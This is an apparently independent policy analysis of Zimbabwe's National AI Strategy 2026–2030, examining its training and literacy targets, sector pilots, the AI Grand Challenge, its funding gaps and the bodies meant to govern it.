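Kazunga reports in *New AI strategy positions Zimbabwe for innovation, sovereignty and Vision 2030* that the two centres of excellence would be within universities. They would have plenty of students to choose from. Amonimo cites UNESCO's profile of the country, in which Zimbabwe ranked 17th in the world for science and engineering graduates in the 2023 Global Innovation Index, even though it was near the bottom of the index overall. Zimbabwe's weakness comes after graduation, when few get advanced training or the computing power to practise on, and many leave.

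The Zimbabwe Artificial Intelligence Institute, a separate body that works with Econet's and Cassava's AI businesses, has begun to offer the advanced training. It is probably the result of the plans for a private-sector-led AI institute that Mavetera mentioned in March. Daily News' *Zimbabwe trains 40 innovators in advanced AI modelling* (2026) covers the first course of the institute's academy, held at the Harare Institute of Technology on 30 November and 1 December. All 40 participants were supposed to have an AI concept or a working prototype already. Cassava's engineers helped them prepare data, fine-tune their own models and put the finished systems into service, and lecturers from five universities taught the theory.

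Sixteen of the 40 had won a competition run by the Postal and Telecommunications Regulatory Authority of Zimbabwe (POTRAZ), the telecoms regulator. Another 14 held computing grants from AISCA, a foundation launched in Rwanda in May. Daily News does not report where the other ten came from. Interest in the POTRAZ competition far exceeded the places available, with 710 entries, from which the organisers picked 60 people for a six-day residential bootcamp. Two days with an engineer can get a stalled prototype working again, but they can't replace a degree or a year in a good laboratory.

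To meet its target of 50,000 certificates between the launch and the end of 2030, Zimbabwe would have to issue an average of about 870 a month. The open university's course and the academy's together account for roughly 230 people, including the teachers abroad, or about eight days' worth at that pace. Other courses have also run. Chafikaso's *Media commission trains journalists in AI, information access* describes one on the ethical use of AI. Even if the true total is ten times as high, it is still less than three months' worth.

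How hard it is to reach the target of 50,000 depends on what training counts. The academy plans basic, intermediate and advanced courses, and ICDL's certificates begin with ordinary computer skills. If a spreadsheet certificate counts, the government could reach the target without training many people who can build or check an AI system. A breakdown by level would show whether that had happened.

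Magaya argues that Zimbabwe is training engineers but also needs to train lawyers, judges, magistrates and compliance officers. Companies can already use software to refuse a loan or screen out a job applicant, and a magistrate who hears a complaint about such a decision needs to know what to ask. Training people in these legal and compliance roles would be a good use of a few hundred of the 50,000 certificates.

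### Reaching 60% of adults

To cover 60 per cent of adults by the end of 2030, the Nzwisiso.ai campaign would have to reach about 83,000 new people every month from the launch on 13 March 2026. The 2022 census counted about 8 million people aged 18 or older, so 60 per cent is 4.8 million.

| Assumption | Adults to reach | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Adult population stays at 8 million, counting from the launch | 4.8 million | 83,000 |
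| Adult population grows 1.5% a year, counting from the launch | 5.5 million | 95,000 |
| Same growth, but the campaign starts in September 2027 | 5.5 million | 138,000 |

September 2027 is Mavetera's deadline for starting the flagship projects, and Nzwisiso.ai does not seem to have opened by early December 2026.

Community meetings alone could not achieve even the lowest figure, which would require gathering about 40 new people in each of the country's nearly 2,000 wards every month for almost five years. Social media alone would not be enough either, since most Zimbabweans are offline. National radio could reach several million adults in a few weeks, but hearing a jingle would count towards the target only if the aim is to reach adults rather than make them AI literate. Early coverage described the target as reaching 60% of adults, but Business Times describes it as a 60% adult AI literacy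 rate, which Magaya considers unlikely with the present schedule and resources.

To show that people have learned from the campaign, the government would need to test what they know before it starts and ask the same questions later. According to Made, Cabinet described the campaign in October 2025 as covering both the opportunities and the risks of AI. Sagomba adds that it should teach people how to raise concerns about bias and the use of their data. The test could therefore ask whether a chatbot can give a confident answer that is false, whether a voice message from a relative could be fake, and where to complain if a lender misuses personal data. Testing a random sample of 2,000 adults, including people without phones, would give the share who can answer to within about three percentage points. Asking people whether they understand AI would be cheaper but much less useful because, as O'Sullivan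 told the Harare meeting, most employees rate their digital skills higher than their test results justify.

The first round of testing is becoming urgent because a private campaign has already started. *Econet steps up drive to make AI accessible to Zimbabweans* (Maya, 2026) reports that Econet's AI subsidiary launched a nationwide drive in October aimed at schools, small businesses and community gatherings, using methods that had popularised EcoCash, the company's mobile money service. Econet knows how to get a new technology into villages and markets, and the government should not ignore that. But Econet wants people to use AI, and a company selling a service has less reason to teach them when not to trust it. Without a survey before the government's own campaign, nobody will be able to separate its effects from those of Econet's.

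### Explaining AI in Shona and Ndebele

Most of this teaching would have to take place in languages with few settled words for AI. A Shona-speaking presenter explaining an algorithm, a model or training data can borrow the English word, describe the concept in a sentence or extend the meaning of an existing word. But the English word may mean nothing to the listener, a full description is slow on air, and an existing word keeps its old meaning. *Hungwaru*, for instance, means cleverness or wisdom, so a name for AI built on it may suggest that the machine's answers deserve trust. Ndebele speakers face the same choices.

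If schools and broadcasters translate AI terms separately, a child might learn one term at school while a parent hears another on the radio. The survey results would then depend as much on which term people had heard as on what they understood. Sagomba complains that the strategy is dense even in English, which suggests that translating it will take a lot of work.

The government has partly addressed this by giving the campaign a Shona name, promising explanations in simple terms and seeking AI applications in both languages. The new AI institute's remit also includes language technology. None of these measures provides an agreed glossary. A glossary of fifty terms, chosen by linguists, teachers and broadcasters and tested on listeners before the campaign opens, would cost very little and would also serve the school syllabus.

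### Keeping experts and bringing them home

The rest of the programme loses value if the people it trains emigrate. The strategy lists brain drain among the country's weaknesses, according to the OECD entry, *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030*. ITWeb Africa calls the problem serious in the IT sector. The commentator Andrew Muvishi, who praises much of the strategy, warns that skilled people may keep leaving unless they have strong incentives to stay.

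Little is public about the Presidential AI Scholarships beyond their name. Whether they help depends partly on how many are awarded, at what level and for study where. Scholarships for study abroad could add to emigration if recipients have no duty to return. The usual remedy is to require recipients to work in Zimbabwe for some years afterwards, but this only works if they can find jobs there that use what they learned.

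"Come Home to Build" is an open invitation to trained Zimbabweans abroad to contribute to the national project. Magaya, who studied law and AI in The Hague and now lives in Harare, saw no sign of it in operation about two months after the launch, and proposed a formal channel for Zimbabweans aged 18 to 35 with such training to advise the government. The state-controlled press is more optimistic. *AI expert returns home to bridge digital skills gap* (Nyeve, 2026) presents Liliosa Padenga, who spent more than 20 years in Britain's technology sector and taught apprentices from HSBC and PwC, as part of a growing trend of returns. But Padenga came back in 2025 intending to rest, and took up AI education after seeing how little of it there was. Magaya had also returned before the invitation appeared. Their cases suggest that some experts will come home for their own reasons, and that the government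 should start by finding and using them.

Mavetera's plan for skills directories and mentorship could do that, and Sagomba expects the Mugove Fund to encourage Zimbabweans abroad to invest their skills as well as their money. Not all of them would have to move. The open university already teaches people in six other countries online, and a Zimbabwean engineer in London or Cape Town could teach a class in Mutare the same way.

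## AI in farming, health care, mining and public services

The third pillar, AI Adoption and Service Transformation, covers how the computers, data and trained people will be used. The OECD entry, *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030*, lists farming, health care, mining and public services as target sectors, along with education, financial services, manufacturing, transport and logistics, energy, environment and climate resilience, and defence and security. The government has much more to do in some of these sectors than in others, since only the state can pool clinic records, for example, while a bank can buy its own software.

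### Farming

The United Nations University (UNU) estimates that about 90% of smallholder farming in Zimbabwe depends on rain. A farmer who plants just before a long dry spell can lose both the seed and the fertiliser. At the launch, Kallon sensibly gave the example of software that advises farmers what to plant, when to plant it and how to stretch scarce water. The software would need rainfall records, soil maps, satellite images and reports of past harvests. Farmers would get the advice by phone or from an extension officer, a government adviser who visits farms. The hope is that fewer plantings would fail and yields would rise.

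FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, already produces crop statistics from satellite images through a programme called EOSTAT. In Zimbabwe, much of the programme's work is getting people to record crop types and yields in the same way, because software needs reliable records from the ground to learn which fields are maize.

The most practical design is POTRAZ's plan for an AI contact centre to make up for the severe shortage of extension officers, described in *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a collection of projects from the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency. The service would work by voice on basic phones and 2G networks, so farmers would not need a smartphone or the ability to read. Typically, such a service turns the caller's question into text, searches a store of farming advice for an answer and reads it aloud. If the software gets the name of a pest wrong, the caller receives advice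 about the wrong pest. The lack of recordings in most official languages would make such errors more likely.

The farmers in UN Zimbabwe's report on digital agriculture are tired of registering and hearing nothing back, so they may be reluctant to supply more data. A phone line that answers their questions would at least give them something in return.

### Health care

UN Zimbabwe describes the health project as a system to anticipate outbreaks and direct resources, whereas NewsDay reports "predictive healthcare diagnostics". An outbreak forecast, such as the malaria forecast a university team might build on Project Pangolin, doesn't require patients' names. Health officials would use it to decide where to send tests and drugs, so it would help only if those supplies were available.

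Diagnosis requires scans or records from individual patients. Software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis is well established, and the World Health Organization has recommended it since 2021 for people aged 15 and over. A nurse at a clinic with an X-ray machine but no radiologist could use it to decide which patients need a laboratory test.

Bangure, a technology researcher writing in NewsDay, suggests using AI for drug supply chains. This may be the best place to start because clinics already count their stock, the user would be a district pharmacist, and a bad forecast is usually easier to correct than a missed diagnosis.

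### Mining

Mnangagwa promised safer mines, more accurate exploration and better use of energy and water. Kallon said the benefits would also include less environmental damage and minerals that buyers can trace to their source. Geologists would train a model on maps, drill samples and the locations of known deposits, then use it to estimate where undrilled ground is likely to hold minerals, so that they drill fewer holes that find nothing. To improve safety, engineers would use readings from sensors on machines and rock faces to predict breakdowns and collapses.

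Large mining companies hold most of this data and can buy the tools without a national strategy. Small-scale miners, who produce more than half of Zimbabwe's gold, mostly have neither sensors nor drill records. The state could probably help them most by digitising and publishing its geological maps.

### Public administration

In government offices, AI is meant to cut queues, delays and losses of public money. Amonimo lists fraud checks in procurement among the planned uses. Software could compare bids, company registrations and payments, and flag anything odd for an auditor to review, such as two rival bidders with the same phone number or a price double what another ministry paid.

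Most of the flags would be false alarms. Suppose 200 of 10,000 contracts are corrupt, and the software catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the legitimate ones. It would flag 160 corrupt contracts and 490 legitimate ones, so only about one in four flagged contracts would be corrupt. That is still much better than choosing contracts at random, where only one in 50 would be corrupt. But the software helps only if there are enough auditors and they do not answer to the officials they are checking.

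Since the launch, the finance ministry has announced AI plans for 2027, and the social welfare minister made proposals in November 2026 against the background of a survey that put citizen satisfaction at 65.31%. That single score is a weak guide to what software should fix, because people may dislike the queue, the decision or the size of the payment, and AI can do little about the size of the payment.

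Kallon told the launch audience that AI could improve the targeting of social protection. That would be harder than shortening queues, because a model that estimates poverty from digital records has the least information about households without such records, many of which are among the poorest.

### The AI Grand Challenge

The government's main way of finding new tools is the AI Grand Challenge, an annual competition open to students, researchers, start-ups and other entrepreneurs. The ICT ministry launched it at a public event in Harare soon after the strategy's launch, and chose food security as the first theme. By early June, more than 50 qualified teams had registered, according to Amonimo.

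The competition then became broader. The POTRAZ competition whose winners later trained at the AI academy was the AI for Impact Challenge, or AI4I, held in July and August. Zhakata (2026), in *AI challenge to drive Zimbabwe’s digital transformation*, reports that Mavetera described it as "the implementation framework for the AI Grand Challenge". Musiwa, in *AI Grand Challenge to target real-world problem solving*, instead describes the Grand Challenge as part of AI4I. Both articles appeared in the state-controlled Herald. In practice the two look like one competition, but AI4I accepted ideas for many sectors. Its four tracks (data, design, development and deployment) sorted entrants by type of work, and none was specifically for food.

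NUST (2026), the National University of Science and Technology in Bulawayo, gives the numbers at each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications | 738 |
| Unique entries | 710 |
| Places at the six-day bootcamp in Mutare | 60 |
| Winners | 16 |

Entrants received business training and technical help at the bootcamp, which Mavetera had scheduled for 27 July to 1 August. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Zimbabwe opens AI for Impact Challenge with up to $80,000 in funding* that selected teams could get up to $80,000, although the only package NUST describes was worth $12,000.

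That package went to a NUST team of two students and a 2024 graduate, who won the design track with Indimi, a tool for local government. Indimi analyses data on public services to show where language barriers keep people from using them, so that officials can direct resources there. The team will develop the tool further at the National Innovation Acceleration Centre, improve its local-language data and then try to install it in government systems.

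Indimi is a reasonable idea, but it will not directly increase maize production. By early December neither POTRAZ nor the ICT ministry appears to have named a food-security winner or put any winning tool into regular use. The 16 winners were still working on their prototypes at the academy on 1 December, Daily News reported.

Martin Muduva, whom Musiwa calls the strategy's co-architect, said success would depend on how many solutions people adopt, not how many are submitted. So far the organisers can report only submissions and prizes, but four months is a short time to get from a bootcamp to a working public service, so it is too early to call this a failure. Bangure had warned before the event that prototypes are often abandoned afterwards unless a ministry or company is ready to pilot them.

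### The two farm targets

The strategy's targets for the food-security round are for the winning tool to reach 25% of its target farmers and for average maize yields to rise by 15% in pilot areas that use AI tools.

The first target depends on who counts as a target farmer. If the winners design a tool for 20,000 farmers in one district, they need to reach 5,000. If the tool is for all smallholders, who make up well over a million households, they need to reach more than 250,000. The organisers could make the target easy by defining the group narrowly afterwards. They also need to define "reach" so that a farmer who registers once and never calls again does not count the same as one who uses the advice from planting to harvest.

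The yield target is more meaningful but much harder to measure, because rainfall changes Zimbabwe's maize yields by far more than 15%. The table uses harvest totals from the government's crop assessments and assumes about 1.9 million hectares of maize each year, so the yields are approximate.

| Harvest | Maize crop | Yield per hectare | Change in crop from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.30 million tonnes | 1.2 tonnes | – |
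| 2024 (El Niño drought) | 0.63 million tonnes | 0.3 tonnes | −72% |
| 2025 | 1.82 million tonnes | 1.0 tonnes | +187% |

A before-and-after comparison cannot detect the target gain, which is 150 kilograms per hectare on a yield of one tonne, because yields vary far more than that from year to year. They almost tripled between the 2024 and 2025 harvests, so even a useless app introduced between the two would have seemed to work. An excellent app introduced a year earlier would have appeared to cut yields sharply because the 2024 harvest was so poor.

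Comparing villages with and without the tool in the same season solves this problem. Suppose both groups harvest 0.4 tonnes per hectare in a dry year. In the next, wetter year, the villages with the tool harvest 1.15 tonnes per hectare and the others 1.0. Yields in the villages with the tool rose by nearly 190%, but the tool accounts for only the 15% difference between the groups.

The organisers should choose the villages by lottery so that the gap reflects the tool's effect. If farmers volunteered, the keenest would join, and their fields would probably have done better anyway. The lottery should assign whole villages rather than single farmers because neighbours share advice. The researchers should also count everyone in the chosen villages, including people who ignore the tool, and weigh the maize from marked plots instead of relying on farmers' estimates.

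Choosing the pilot areas by lottery would also help account for other causes of better harvests. According to Equity Axis, the government planned to place a tractor in each of about 35,000 villages before the 2026–27 season. If the pilot areas got working tractors first, gains from better ploughing could be wrongly attributed to the AI tool.

If yields differ between farms by about 60% of the average, such a trial would need roughly 250 farmers in each group to detect a 15% effect four times out of five. But farms in the same village have similar soil and rain, so each adds less information. This raises the number to about 1,000 farmers in each group, or 20 in each of 50 villages, which is affordable for a national flagship.

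The 15% figure looks optimistic. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach's 2019 review in *Science* found that farm advice by mobile phone in sub-Saharan Africa and India raised yields by about 4% on average. AI may do better by answering each farmer's own question. But a trial designed to detect a 15% gain would probably miss a 4% gain, which might still be worthwhile from a cheap phone service.

The planting calendar also limits the time available for AI farming tools. Zimbabwe's farmers plant their main maize crop around November and harvest from about April. A tool that was not ready by early December 2026 has missed most of this season's planting decisions, so the first full season it could support would end with the 2028 harvest. That leaves three harvests before the strategy ends, and drought could easily affect one of them.

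### Too many sectors at once

In Business Times, Magaya counts twelve target sectors and doubts that the state has the capacity to carry out the plan. Each sector needs usable data, a budget, and officials who understand both the work and the software, and Zimbabwe is short of all of these. Spreading its few specialists over twelve sectors could leave each with a pilot instead of a finished service. In its research on farming, UNU likewise found that digital tools bring measurable benefits when institutions support them, but that isolated projects have little effect.

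Defenders can answer that the government need not do everything on the list itself or all at once. The strategy has three phases, the Grand Challenge began with one theme, and banks and mines can pay for their own systems. A ministry left off the list would also have less reason to share its data with Project Pangolin.

This answer works for finance, large-scale mining and most of manufacturing. It is weaker for farming, health care and public administration, where the state holds much of the data and employs many of the users. The competition was the one attempt at focus, and within a few months it had widened from food security to almost everything. The government would do better to concentrate its own specialists on two services until they work. The farmers' phone line and the procurement checks are good candidates because both have an obvious user and a result that outsiders could measure.

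### Who would gain

Even successful tools may mostly help people who are already connected. INWEH (2026), the UN University's institute for water and environment, lists unreliable and expensive rural internet and low digital literacy among the obstacles for smallholders. The first farm target could widen this gap, because farmers who are online are the cheapest to reach. If they make up at least a quarter of the target farmers, a team could meet the target without reaching anyone offline. Reporting results separately for farmers without smartphones would remove the incentive to neglect them.

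The promised incentives for businesses that adopt AI have a similar bias. If they are tax breaks, they will be worth a lot to a mining company but won't help a market trader who files no tax return.

The government replies that the strategy gives particular attention to rural communities, women, young people and small firms. There is some evidence of this, but from only one hub. In October the government opened the country's first rural AI hub, at a vocational training centre in the remote district of Gokwe North, with 20 laptops and 52 students, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Zimbabwe Opens First Rural AI Hub in Gokwe North*. That is one laptop for every two or three students, which is workable for a class.

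Voice services are a better option because they suit the phones people already own. They could even narrow the gap, since a farmer who never sees an extension officer has more to gain from basic advice than one who employs an agronomist. UNU also recommends spending public money on digital training for women, young people and older farmers, and on rural broadband through the Universal Service Fund, which exists to extend communications to underserved areas.

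### Jobs

Mnangagwa and Mavetera present AI as a source of jobs, and Kallon spoke of retraining "as jobs evolve". In UN Zimbabwe's account of the launch, none of them estimated how many jobs AI would create or remove.

Most Zimbabweans work on farms or in informal trade, where AI is unlikely to replace many people soon. The contact centre would mostly do work that nobody does now, because there are no extension officers to do it. The risk is greater for junior clerks in ministries, banks and phone companies, because software can process documents, answer routine enquiries and check accounts. These jobs are a small share of the total, but many school-leavers and graduates hope to get them, and UNDP already describes youth unemployment as high. In mining, sending fewer people underground would save lives but also eliminate jobs.

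New jobs for AI developers alone will not make up for this, as even a successful start-up may employ only a few dozen people. Most new jobs would have to come from farms, shops and factories that grow because AI tools make them more productive. The government could decide now what happens to clerks whose work is taken over by software. It is short of extension officers and auditors, so it has plenty of other work to offer them if it pays for retraining.

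## Paying for the strategy

The government has not published a cost for any part of the strategy, including retraining clerks. Magaya, who read all 73 pages twice for Business Times, found no implementation budget and calls the five flagship initiatives "commitments without numbers". The StratML version of the government's text includes an objective to attract domestic and foreign investment, but no amount. The OECD entry, *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030*, describes indicators, dashboards and annual reviews, but no budget.

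Even in the state-controlled *Herald*, Kazunga wrote that the strategy had less detail on financing and on incentives for large investors than the plans of China, the United States, Europe and India. Sagomba, in *Everything AI*, asked the ICT ministry to follow the strategy with a policy that has budget lines, and warned that without resources the strategy would go unused. The Habari Network identified gaps in rural connectivity, which Project Pangolin needs to serve the whole country, and in staffing for the new governing bodies.

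Mavetera conceded at the launch that the plan needed significant investment, according to Madzianike, which is the closest thing to an official answer on funding. The strategy gives no dollar estimate for its first phase, which ends in 2026. It is reasonable to leave out a five-year total, since chip prices change quickly and a published guess can become a limit on spending, but that doesn't explain why the first phase has no estimate.

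A rough estimate for four items is $60 million, or $15 million a year from 2027 to 2030. This is based on assumed costs of $30 million for a Tier IV data centre, $15 million for a small computing cluster, $5 million for 50,000 professional certificates at $100 each, and $10 million to start the Mugove Fund. The estimate leaves out salaries, electricity, rural connections, teacher training and the public campaign, so the full cost would be considerably higher.

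### The ICT ministry's budget

The ministry that leads the strategy would struggle to pay even that. Ntali's *Funding Gaps Could Undermine Digital Transformation* (2026), a report for the news site 263Chat, gives the figures that Mavetera presented to a pre-budget seminar in Bulawayo in October. The dollar amounts below assume an exchange rate of 26 Zimbabwe Gold (ZiG), the national currency, to the US dollar.

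| ICT ministry | ZiG | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Requested for 2027 | 12.72 billion | 489 million |
| Proposed allocation for 2027 | 1.03 billion | 40 million |
| Revised budget for 2026 | 763.5 million | 29 million |
| Released by the Treasury by 30 September 2026 | 344.6 million | 13 million |
| Spent by 30 September 2026 | about 255 million | 10 million |

Mavetera emphasised the first two rows, and said 2027 would be the fourth year running in which the ministry got less than a tenth of what it needed. Ministries have an incentive to ask for more than they expect to get, so that comparison probably exaggerates the problem. The lower rows are more worrying. Nine months into 2026, when the strategy's foundations were supposed to be laid, the Treasury had released 45% of the ministry's budget. "An allocation that has not been released cannot pay a supplier," Mavetera told the seminar.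 The ministry had also left about a quarter of the released money unspent, and she admitted that it had to improve its own procurement.

The $15 million a year from the rough bill is therefore more than the whole ministry received in those nine months, and well over a third of the proposed allocation for 2027.

Finance minister Mthuli Ncube presented the 2027 budget on 19 November, three weeks after the seminar, so the final allocation may differ from the proposal, though a large increase would be surprising. The proposed ICT allocation is 0.29% of the national spending ceiling, which New Zimbabwe's *Tagwirei's New Ministry Says 2027 Budget Allocation Is Inadequate* (2026) puts at ZiG358.3 billion. Mavetera put the ministry's share in 2021 at 0.46%. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe's Security Sector Gets Major Boost in 2027 Budget* (2026) reports ZiG59.5 billion for defence, home affairs and the president's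 office, about 58 times the proposed ICT allocation. It also reports that ministries have often received far less than their approved budgets, and that a drought is likely to strain spending further.

Neither year's budget is known to have a line for AI, but some spending outside the ICT ministry is useful to the strategy. The same budget earmarks ZiG1.1 billion for the statistics agency Zimstat, more than the proposed allocation for the ICT ministry, and Zimstat's data is an obvious input for Project Pangolin. Ncube also wants AI in his own ministry. The Zimbabwe Mail's *Treasury Targets AI, Accountability and SOE Reform for 2027* (2026) reports that he told officials to treat its adoption as an urgent short-term priority.

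The government's 2027 infrastructure programme allocates ZiG1.1 billion of its ZiG45 billion to ICT, according to *2027 Budget allocates US$1,7bn to infrastructure development* (Matabvu, 2026). This probably overlaps with the ministry's allocation, so the two should not be added together. Ncube said the programme would favour advanced and stalled projects. That should help the upgrade of the National Data Centre more than a platform that officials have yet to build.

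### How the Mugove Fund would work

iAfrica reports that, under the strategy, the Mugove Fund would invest government money alongside private money in "certified" AI start-ups. The fund is also meant to support research and community projects. University research usually needs grants that nobody expects back, rather than investment made in the hope of selling a stake at a profit.

The government has not explained what "certified" means. It could mean that a company is registered and locally owned, that an expert panel has judged it innovative, or that its product has passed a safety test. If it means that a firm has been through the Innovation Crucible sandbox, very few firms could apply at first, because the sandbox's first group is supposed to be five to seven financial technology and telecoms firms. Start-ups in other fields, such as farming, would have to wait. A simple registration test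 for companies, with separate safety checks for products that could hurt people, would avoid this.

The government has also not announced how the fund and private investors would share risk and profit. Suppose the fund puts $1 million into a group of start-ups and private investors put in $3 million. On equal terms, each side would get back a share proportional to its investment. Alternatively, the government could take the first losses and cap its own profit to attract investors who would otherwise stay away. The table assumes a cap of 5% a year over five years.

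| Money returned from $4 million | Equal terms | Government takes first losses, with capped profit |
|---|---|---|
| $2.4 million | Government $0.6m, investors $1.8m | Government $0, investors $2.4m |
| $8 million | Government $2.0m, investors $6.0m | Government $1.3m, investors $6.7m |

In the bad case, first-loss terms cut the private investors' loss from 40% to 20% and wipe out the public money. That might be worth it if the investors would not have invested otherwise. But co-investment is attractive mainly because private investors check a company carefully when their own money is at risk, and they have less reason to do so the more of the loss the government takes.

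It is not clear who would choose the companies. Private co-investors may not prevent the favouritism that Sagomba worries about, since a well-connected investor could use the fund to protect a bad investment. An independent selection panel would help, as would publishing every investment with its terms and the names of the company's owners.

The source of the public money matters most, because the government has already failed to finance an earlier fund. Zimbabwe set up a National Venture Capital Fund in 2021 to buy stakes in start-ups and small firms. Bulawayo24's *Zimbabwe seeks high-net-worth partners for startups fund* (2024) reports that three years later it was still dormant for lack of government resources, and the Treasury was looking for wealthy individuals to get it going. The deputy finance minister, David Mnangagwa, who is the president's son, told Launch Base Africa (2024), "We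 are getting there". A second fund that relies on the government seems unlikely to do better unless it also has its own income.

The Insider, a Zimbabwean news site, reported on the 2018 launch of an earlier ICT innovation fund, to which telecoms companies contributed 1% of their revenue. That rate would have raised $5.9 million from mobile operators in the first three quarters of 2017. At that pace, the fund would have reached its $25 million target in a little over three years. A similar levy is the most plausible source of money for the Mugove Fund, although phone users might pay for it through higher prices.

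By early December 2026 there was no sign that the government had set up the Mugove Fund. It has until September 2027 to meet Mavetera's 18-month promise. For now, the public money available to AI developers is much smaller. If all 16 winners of the AI for Impact Challenge received packages like the NUST team's, the total would be under $200,000.

### Three private dollars for each public dollar

The strategy's target is for private investment in AI to be three times public investment by 2030, Amonimo reports.

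| Public investment, 2027–2030 | Private investment needed | Private investment per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $3 million | $0.75 million |
| $10 million | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| $60 million (the rough bill above) | $180 million | $45 million |

Reliable totals for venture investment in Zimbabwe are hard to find, though Kazunga lists limited venture capital among the country's persistent problems. The middle row would require 15 AI deals of $500,000 every year. That looks very ambitious, given that the country's own venture fund was dormant for its first three years.

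The Joint SDG Fund's *Zimbabwe Renewable Energy Fund (REF) 2.0* describes a plan with about the same ratio, to raise $100 million and unlock more than $300 million of investment after a first fund of $30 million. But that money is for the wider region as well as Zimbabwe, and a solar company has panels it can pledge as collateral and customers who pay every month, while most AI start-ups have neither. In a 2019 study for the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, Attridge and Engen found that each dollar from development banks brought in about 75 cents of private money on average in developing countries, and 37 cents in the poorest ones. Development banks are not the same as a national budget, but a ratio of three to one would be four times their average.

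The target is a ratio of three private dollars to each public dollar, so the government could meet it by spending very little. If the government spent $1 million and private firms spent $3 million, it would meet the target. If they spent $30 million and $60 million, it would miss, even though more than twenty times as much money would go into AI. Counting a single private data centre, such as the one Econet plans near Harare's airport, could also put the ratio far above three even if no more start-ups were funded. Setting a minimum for public spending and counting start-ups separately would make the target meaningful.

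### Incentives for businesses

At the launch, President Mnangagwa said his administration "stands ready to offer incentives" to businesses that use AI to become more efficient and productive. NewsDay's account of the speech mentions no tax rate, customs duty or grant, and Kassouwi also reports the offer without details. The 2027 budget was the natural place for those details. The Zimbabwe Mail's *Zimbabwe 2027 Ministerial Budget Allocations* (2026) appeared beside a headline about tax cuts in that budget, but there is no evidence linking those cuts to AI. It is unclear whether any tax or customs measure has followed from the president's offer.

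Who benefits would depend on the measure chosen. If companies paid tax at 25% and could deduct 150% of their AI spending from taxable profit, a profitable bank that spent $100,000 would save $12,500 more than with an ordinary 100% deduction, but a start-up with no profit would save nothing that year. Lower customs duty on servers would help the start-up straight away, because importers pay duty whether or not they make a profit. It wouldn't help a firm that rents its computing abroad.

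Sagomba suggests tax relief or matched funding for firms that create jobs and can show they have passed on skills, with safeguards against subsidies that mainly enrich foreign owners. Requiring jobs and skills transfer is a better test than requiring only the use of AI, which any company could meet by subscribing to a chatbot.

### Debt, currency and outside money

Zimbabwe would find it hard to borrow for a data centre, which is how most governments would pay for one. It has been in arrears to the World Bank and other official lenders for more than two decades, and this largely shuts it out of new loans from them. It is now under a Staff-Monitored Programme, in which staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) track a government's economic policies without lending it money. A good record could help Zimbabwe reach a deal on its arrears, but this is unlikely to produce cheap loans early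 enough to pay for much of a plan that ends in 2030. According to The Zimbabwe Mail, the deputy finance minister has also listed debt servicing and raising development aid among his ministry's weaknesses.

*Zimbabwe's First Renewable Energy Fund*, a case study by the UN Capital Development Fund, explains that credit-rating requirements often hold back development banks, even those willing to consider lending to Zimbabwe. The remaining sources of funding are grants, private investors and bilateral loans like the Chinese one that paid for the first computing centre.

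Currency risk affects both the budget and investors. The ZiG, introduced in April 2024, lost about 43% of its official value in a single devaluation that September, but has been fairly steady since. The ministry's allocation is in ZiG and Nvidia's prices are in dollars, so another fall of that size would cut the dollar value of the 2027 allocation from $40 million to about $23 million. A start-up with foreign investors and earnings in ZiG would then have to increase its sales by about 75% to restore their dollar value.

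The telecoms levy would have faced the same danger. In early 2018 the government still treated a dollar in a Zimbabwean bank account as equal to a US dollar. By the end of 2019 the official rate was about 17 to one, so $5.9 million in operator contributions left in a local account over that period would have shrunk to roughly $350,000. The Mugove Fund should therefore keep its money in US dollars, which Zimbabweans already use for much of their business.

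Outside partners have so far offered more practical help than money. Cassava supplied engineers for the AI academy's first course, and Daily News reports that the ITU gave technical support. The UN has offered help with renewable energy, which would go through the Joint SDG Fund, but UN Zimbabwe gives no amount for the strategy. The Zimbabwe Mail's *Strive Masiyiwa's Cassava Technologies Seeks $1B for African AI Hubs* (2026) describes talks with American and Middle Eastern investors, but the money would be for data centres across Africa, and none of it is promised to Zimbabwe.

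Help in kind can greatly extend the ministry's reach. Mavetera told the Bulawayo seminar that her ministry had directly trained 9,000 people in 2026, while its partners had reached another 135,227. She also warned that the ministry still has to pay for the internet subscriptions, electricity, maintenance and technical support that donated equipment needs.

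## The bodies that run the strategy and check its progress

Money is limited, so someone has to choose which projects to fund and check whether they worked. The strategy proposes a National AI Council, an AI Strategy Implementation Office (the Implementation Office), technical working groups and a National Digital Regulatory Committee (the Digital Regulatory Committee). The roles of the first three in this table come from the OECD entry, *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030*.

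| Body | Job | Members and chair | Reports to | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Council | Sets direction, oversees annual reviews | None named | Unclear | No sign that it exists |
| Implementation Office | Coordinates, carries out and monitors the work | None named | ICT ministry | No sign that it exists |
| Technical working groups | Support the Implementation Office | None named | Probably the Implementation Office | No sign that they exist |
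| Digital Regulatory Committee | Regulates AI | No members named, and accounts of the chair conflict | POTRAZ, in most accounts | No known appointments |

The membership of these bodies matters because the OECD entry describes the first three as the way for people outside government to keep a say while the government carries out the strategy. If the Council consists of ministers and company directors, farmers and disability groups, who had little visible part in the drafting, will also have little influence on how the strategy is carried out.

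The number of working groups is also unclear. The OECD entry calls them sector-specific, which would mean about twelve. Tashinga Magaya's review in Business Times puts them under each pillar, which would mean at least six. With eight people in each group, there would be about 96 seats to fill in the first case and at least 48 in the second, which matters because Zimbabwe is short of specialists.

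Dennis Magaya, chairman of AI Institute Africa, told ITWeb Africa that the strategy stands out in southern Africa for its strong governance structure, which could align public institutions around common priorities. The planned division of labour is sensible, but the Implementation Office would sit inside one ministry and need the cooperation of the health and agriculture ministries, which it has no reported power to compel. None of the bodies has a legal basis in an Act of Parliament.

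The Habari Network gives a different list that includes an Ethics Board and a dedicated Parliamentary Committee alongside the Council. No other account mentions those two bodies, so the list is probably wrong. The Habari Network's warning about friction between overlapping bodies also applies to the real list.

### Who chairs the Digital Regulatory Committee

Most accounts place the Committee within POTRAZ, including Amonimo's and one by Tashinga Magaya, who worked from the full text. MISA's *Legislative and Regulatory Reform in Zimbabwe’s Digital Sector* (2026) instead describes a committee chaired by the President, with the ICT ministry as its secretariat, and a separate "Steering Committee" in POTRAZ.

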